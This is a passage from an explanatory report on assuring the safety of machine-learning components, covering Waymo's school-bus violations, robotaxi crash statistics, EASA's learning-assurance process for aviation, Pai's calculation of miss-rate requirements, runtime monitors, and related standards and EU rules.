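These faults resemble the high-failure regions on DeepHyperion's maps, except that Waymo found them on public roads. A towed truck or a chain across a driveway is too rare to affect an average much. The experiments with physical cars showed that simulation can also miss such failures.

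When a company knows of a weakness and has no reliable fix, it can keep the cars out of that situation. Koopman argued that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its cars' operating conditions until it could show that it had solved the problem, and he noted that districts publish their bus stops and timetables. Waymo took this approach to later faults. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA said in acknowledging the recall that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after another recall, over cars that could enter closed construction zones at speed.

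In the school bus case, Waymo kept its cars on the road and relied on the software update. Stopping for several hours every school day would have lost Waymo a lot of business. Waymo might also reasonably argue that some of its passengers would have travelled with more dangerous human drivers instead, though that argument depends on how much safer its cars are overall.

### The crash record

The main evidence on that comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). They compared crashes during driverless trips up to January 2025 with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.

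The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 96 per cent below the human rate for those causing an injury (95 per cent interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent below it for those setting off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

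Waymo employees wrote this study, and its benchmark required some judgement. The police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, while Waymo must report its own, so analysts have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. Airbag deployments are a better measure because they are harder to overlook. The figures for human drivers also include drunk drivers and old cars. Including them is right for a city that wants fewer injuries, but Waymo might do less well against a sober driver in a new car.

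Insurance claims address part of this criticism. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims, which take account of who was at fault, with those expected of human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26. Waymo also had far fewer claims when the comparison used only recent car models. All of this is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, although it predates the August 2025 release.

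No comparably careful figures are public for school buses. Waymo said in December 2025 that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. A rough calculation by Koopman suggests the opposite. Austin had about 200 Waymos and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. For human drivers, he estimated around 1 per 100 cars, based on more than 7,000 violations.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road. Waymo's roughly 2,000 cars drive two million miles a week between them, or about 50,000 miles per car each year, four or five times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from about twelvefold to about threefold. Even this is very rough, because it doesn't account for how many stopped buses each group meets.

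Robotaxis also repeat mistakes differently from people. Austin's school police said that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so citing one car does not change how it drives until engineers find the cause. A good update can then correct the whole fleet at once.

### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are too rare for the crash comparisons above to settle whether robotaxis kill fewer people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show this. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the number of miles without a death needed to show at 95 per cent confidence that the cars' rate is no higher is

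n = −ln 0.05 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20 per cent would mean driving them until there had been about 96 deaths. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by early December 2026. Its fleet has grown since NHTSA gave that weekly rate, so the total has probably passed 275 million.

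But the calculation assumes no deaths. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If such crashes count against the cars, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Counting only deaths that the cars caused would favour Waymo, but the human rate would then need the same adjustment. The national rate also includes country roads and motorways. If people on the streets where Waymo operates die half as often per mile, all these distances double.

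Koopman's more basic objection is that earlier versions of the software drove most of Waymo's miles. The August 2025 release was on most of the fleet for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles. Even if nobody had died in that time, one could conclude only that the fatality rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. To count older miles, Waymo has to show that a new version is at least as safe as the last one in the ways that matter, but the August release was less safe around school buses.

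Crash statistics would have been very slow to reveal that fault. According to Education Week, Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 5,000 a week that have stopped for children and illegally pass one in 1,000 of them, which makes five violations a week. If one in 1,000 violations ended with the car hitting a child, there would be only one such collision in about four years, during which the fleet would drive 400 million miles. That would hardly change the overall injury rate, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptably dangerous around school buses.

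Violations are frequent enough to count before anyone is hurt. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses would very probably reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000. A simulator can run that many for every release, as long as each encounter continues until the bus retracts its stop arm and the simulated remote assistants sometimes answer wrongly.

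## Aviation's rules for learned components: what counts as sufficient evidence

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that new equipment is safe before anyone flies with it, whereas Waymo did not need a regulator's approval to install the August 2025 release on its cars. Aviation's approval methods were developed for hand-written software, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting them to learned components since 2020. As of early December 2026, neither EASA's rules nor the industry standard meant to support them was finished.

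### How aviation approves software

Engineers begin by listing the ways an aircraft's functions could fail, and grade each failure by its worst credible effect. This grade sets a limit on how often the failure may occur (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The engineers then divide this allowance among the parts of the system.

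Only hardware gets a share of the allowed failure probability. The main software guideline, DO-178C, deliberately omits failure probabilities and calls for a careful development process, with more checks where a failure would do more harm. Engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can write code for it, and record which code serves which requirement. They also measure how much of the code their tests run. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

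A neural network can pass all these checks without anyone learning much about it. A single image may run all of its code. That code is easy to trace, but an engineer can't point to the parameters that meet the requirement "detect a No Entry sign". A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began by documenting such gaps. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI.

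Pai expects regulators to require two things of learned components: a careful process, as for software, and a numerical failure allowance, as for hardware.

### EASA's learning-assurance process

EASA calls its process learning assurance. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down one side and tests working back up the other. Learning assurance adds steps for data and training at the bottom, which turn the V into a W. For a component that detects No Entry signs at airports, the steps would be roughly these:

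1. Define the operating conditions, including the distances, taxiing speeds, light, weather and types of sign.
2. Turn these conditions into requirements for the data, such as how many images of wet signs at night the developers need and how they will check the labels. Then collect the data and check them against the requirements.
3. Plan and record the training, including the type of network, the settings and the rule for choosing the final version.
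4. Test the trained model on data the developers have not used, including rare and disturbed images.
5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
6. Independently check that the data and the training met their requirements, then test the component in the complete system.

Developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), these conditions guide the selection, collection and preparation of the data and are a key part of the developer's case for approval. If the developers leave low sun out of this definition, for example, nobody will notice that the data contain no images of it.

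*Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) reports the results of a two-year, EU-funded study for EASA of whether developers could carry out these steps with existing methods. The consortium, which included an Airbus subsidiary, worked on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding mid-air collisions (the ACAS Xu networks). It identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tested methods for assessing them.

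None of the methods could isolate any of these factors. All gave vague information that needed expert interpretation, and those tried on speech data gave no helpful results. The consortium still found the methods useful for organising an assessment and dismissed only a few. It also reviewed mathematical bounds on how badly a model could do on new data. It warned that some of the measures behind these bounds are negatively correlated with actual performance, so a developer who chose between models using one of those measures would tend to pick the worse model.

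Step 2 requires evidence that developers cannot yet produce by a standard calculation, so a regulator has to judge whether the developer's reasons for calling the data complete are good enough.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA set out learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper, Issue 2, which covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. EASA describes the paper as a usable first set of objectives but not definitive guidance. It can refer to the paper in individual certification projects, so the paper may affect a manufacturer before any general rule exists. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 in June, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may run with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

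EASA is developing binding rules in two stages. Its first proposal (NPA 2025-07), published in November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. The second will apply them to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the second proposal was due in 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had published neither the second proposal nor its responses to comments on the first.

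The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and at that time hoped to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides, 2025). The committee's page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

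A manufacturer who wants approval today must therefore agree with the regulator on what evidence is sufficient for each project. EASA (2026) gave a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators a list of starting questions, including how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how anyone will notice if performance declines in service. EASA also stressed that using AI cannot justify a lower level of safety.

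### When the model arrives already trained

Gaps in the data are easier to find and fill when developers plan the data before training than when someone checks them afterwards. If the plan requires 2,000 images of signs in fog and the developers have 40, they can see the shortfall and still collect more. An auditor who starts from the finished dataset, as in the X-ray cases, has to think of checking for fog and may then find that nobody recorded the weather.

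Planners can't foresee everything a network will learn, though. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the operating conditions to decide what data to collect before training, and then using the trained model's mistakes to decide what to add or correct. A plan for collecting photographs of bears and dogs might easily have omitted the background, and the model's errors on bears without snow would have revealed the omission.

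Many developers start from a network that another company trained on data they cannot see. They can still produce much of the evidence themselves. They can define their own operating conditions, collect new test data from them, measure the error rate in each region of those conditions, search for failures and check the version that runs on the aircraft. If they collect the test data after the other company has finished training, they also know that the network was not trained on it.

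The buyer can't recover the reasons for choosing the original data, or reliably find out which situations were missing from it. New tests would probably reveal a general weakness in fog, but not a backdoor that responds only to a particular sticker. Even if the supplier hands over a dataset, the buyer has to trust that it is the one used for training or run checks like those Choi and colleagues proposed.

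The safest remedy is to train a new network on data with a known history, perhaps using the supplied network to suggest labels for people to check. Another remedy is to give the supplied network a job in which its mistakes do little harm. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that organisations use in their work. It says a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should meet requirements that match the risk if people rely on its output without such a check.

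### From a failure rate to a requirement on the model

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to calculate what a learned component must achieve. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera supplies images, a neural network checks each one for the sign, and ordinary software combines the results. The pilot is also watching for signs, so losing a warning counts as a minor failure.

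The safety assessment allows the component to miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. A flight passes two such signs on average, so Pai halves the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

The component gets 12 images of a sign before it is too late to warn the pilot. It confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, and fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

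Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The table gives the result for several values of p.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 260 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The limit on the miss rate is therefore 12.4 per cent, and Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. The component could also confirm a sign after five detections instead of six, which would raise the limit to nearly 18 per cent. But this would make false warnings more likely, and Pai has not yet included those.

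He then asks how many test images would show that the network meets the requirement. To keep the measured error within a tolerance ε of the true error, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai takes half the gap between 10 and 12.4 per cent as the tolerance, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The formula then gives 26,393 independent images. This figure is conservative because the formula holds for any distribution of errors. For a miss rate near 10 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images.

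### Where the assumptions matter

In the last row of the table, a network with an unremarkable miss rate of one sign in 50 images appears to meet aviation's strictest requirement when it has 12 images. This result is suspect because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses on different images are independent.

In reality the images are consecutive frames of a video. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The network must detect the sign from at most 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. Low sun that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, a 10 per cent miss rate per image means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

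Much weaker dependence also causes trouble. Suppose the network misses 60 per cent of images in low sun, which affects one sign in 100, and 9.4 per cent of images otherwise. Its overall miss rate is

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 9.4% ≈ 9.9%

so it meets the requirement. But in low sun it misses seven or more of the 12 images about two times in three. It therefore misses about one sign in 150 overall, 33 times the permitted rate.

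Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, provided that developers don't use it to show that they have met them. To show that, they have to test the component on real sequences of images and check the final result as well as the rate per image. In the low-sun example, such a test would expose the problem. By the rule of three, supporting a miss rate of one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss. That is a lot of taxiing but feasible, whereas testing enough to support a rate of one in a billion would not be.

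The calculation also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else in view looks like a No Entry sign, and that the mix of conditions stays the same in service. Its main benefit may be that it makes these assumptions explicit, so engineers can debate and test them.

### Adding a monitor and a fallback

Designers can add a runtime monitor when tests cannot show that a learned component meets the required failure rate. The monitor watches the component and, if something looks wrong, hands control to a simpler system that engineers can verify by ordinary means. EASA's concept paper has a separate part on reducing the risk that remains after testing and analysis.

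With a monitor, the rate of dangerous failures is roughly

rate of dangerous outputs × probability that the monitor misses one

If the component produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, an undetected dangerous output occurs once in ten million hours. This calculation requires the monitor's miss rate on the component's actual failures. Suppose half the dangerous outputs occur in fog, and the monitor misses one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 5 per cent, and undetected dangerous outputs are about 50 times more frequent. A monitor that uses the same camera as the component is likely to have this problem.

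To support a miss rate of one in 1,000, a tester needs to show the monitor about 3,000 dangerous outputs and have it catch them all. Few developers will have collected that many in ordinary use. Adversarial searches can supply them, though the monitor may do better or worse on these than on naturally occurring failures.

Some monitors are meant to detect when the component has left its operating conditions. The National Academies committee points out that such a monitor may itself depend on machine learning. For a car designed to drive only on freeways by day in good weather, satellite positioning can confirm that it is on a freeway, but a camera has to detect fog and will sometimes be wrong.

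Monitors that look for unfamiliar objects can miss them if the network hasn't learned the features that set them apart. A network trained to tell cars from lorries, for example, learns only the features that separate the two. If a new kind of vehicle differs in some other way, the network may represent it just as it represents a car, so the monitor has nothing unusual to detect. Training on more varied data helps, but the committee sees no guarantee that the data will vary in every way that matters.

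A monitor that checks a physical limit is easier to verify. For example, it could use the aircraft's position and speed to calculate whether there is room to stop before the runway edge, without interpreting an image. But it only works for dangers that engineers can express as physical limits.

The monitor also has to act early enough. In the head-on encounter that Katz and colleagues used for one of their proofs, the aircraft were less than a second from meeting, so handing over at that point would have been useless. The fallback must also be safe in every situation where it might take over. Stopping is usually a good fallback for a taxiing aircraft, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

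False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will interrupt pilots 3.6 times an hour, and they may soon learn to ignore it. If the fallback is a person, the designers also have to show that the person can respond correctly in the time available. The Waymo assistant in Michigan did not respond correctly in time. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

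### Safety arguments, cars and the EU AI Act

AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, covers much the same steps as EASA's process, from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. Its distinctive product is a structured argument, in which the developer states a claim, such as "the component detects pedestrians well enough for this car on these roads", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

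Setting out the argument helps a reviewer find a missing step. In the airport example, the argument would include the claim that performance on single images is good enough for whole approaches, and the reviewer could ask for evidence of that. Setting out the argument does not supply the numbers, however. Pai notes that in earlier work on safety arguments for machine learning, researchers recognised the need to connect a model's performance to the safety of the system but did not explain how.

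For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It adds guidance on AI to two existing standards, one on faults in electronics and software and the other on harm from systems that work as designed but perform inadequately. A learned component's failure to detect a pedestrian usually falls under the second, because nothing in the component has broken. Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument backed by evidence. It is not a law, and it leaves the manufacturer to justify how low an error rate has to be.

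The EU AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from, look for gaps and biases, and choose data that suit the intended setting. They must also protect the systems against tampered training data and adversarial inputs, and make them suitably accurate and robust, though the Act doesn't specify acceptable failure rates.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

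Aircraft come under the Act only indirectly, because its requirements for high-risk systems will reach manufacturers through aviation rules. EASA wrote its first proposal in response to those requirements. The amendments moved machinery to a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers waiting for safeguards, which the European Commission has until August 2028 to write into the machinery rules. They give the example of a forklift whose automatic braking fails to detect a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but these do not give workers legal protection.

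### The gap the National Academies found

The main problem that the National Academies committee identified in 2025 is the lack of a precise specification to verify against, which better paperwork would not solve. The available proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not extend to large networks. Verification of most components, unlike that of the small collision-avoidance networks, therefore relies on testing. The tests have to cover the operating conditions, estimate error rates, and look for shortcuts, distribution shift and weakness to attack.

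Progress on that last weakness has been limited. The committee reported that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent on a widely used test of image classifiers under attack.

The committee also argues that a component in an open environment, such as a public road, will keep encountering new things even within its operating conditions. Its developers therefore need a way to notice a new kind of vehicle, collect data on it, retrain the component and change how the car responds. This is hard to reconcile with approval before use. Pai's calculation, for example, applies to a network that does not change after training. Each update would need new evidence, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed.

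Because of such limits, the committee expects that perception components will always make errors, and it wants designers to plan for them. If a car's camera cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down until it can. The required error rate then depends partly on what the rest of the system does when the component is unsure.
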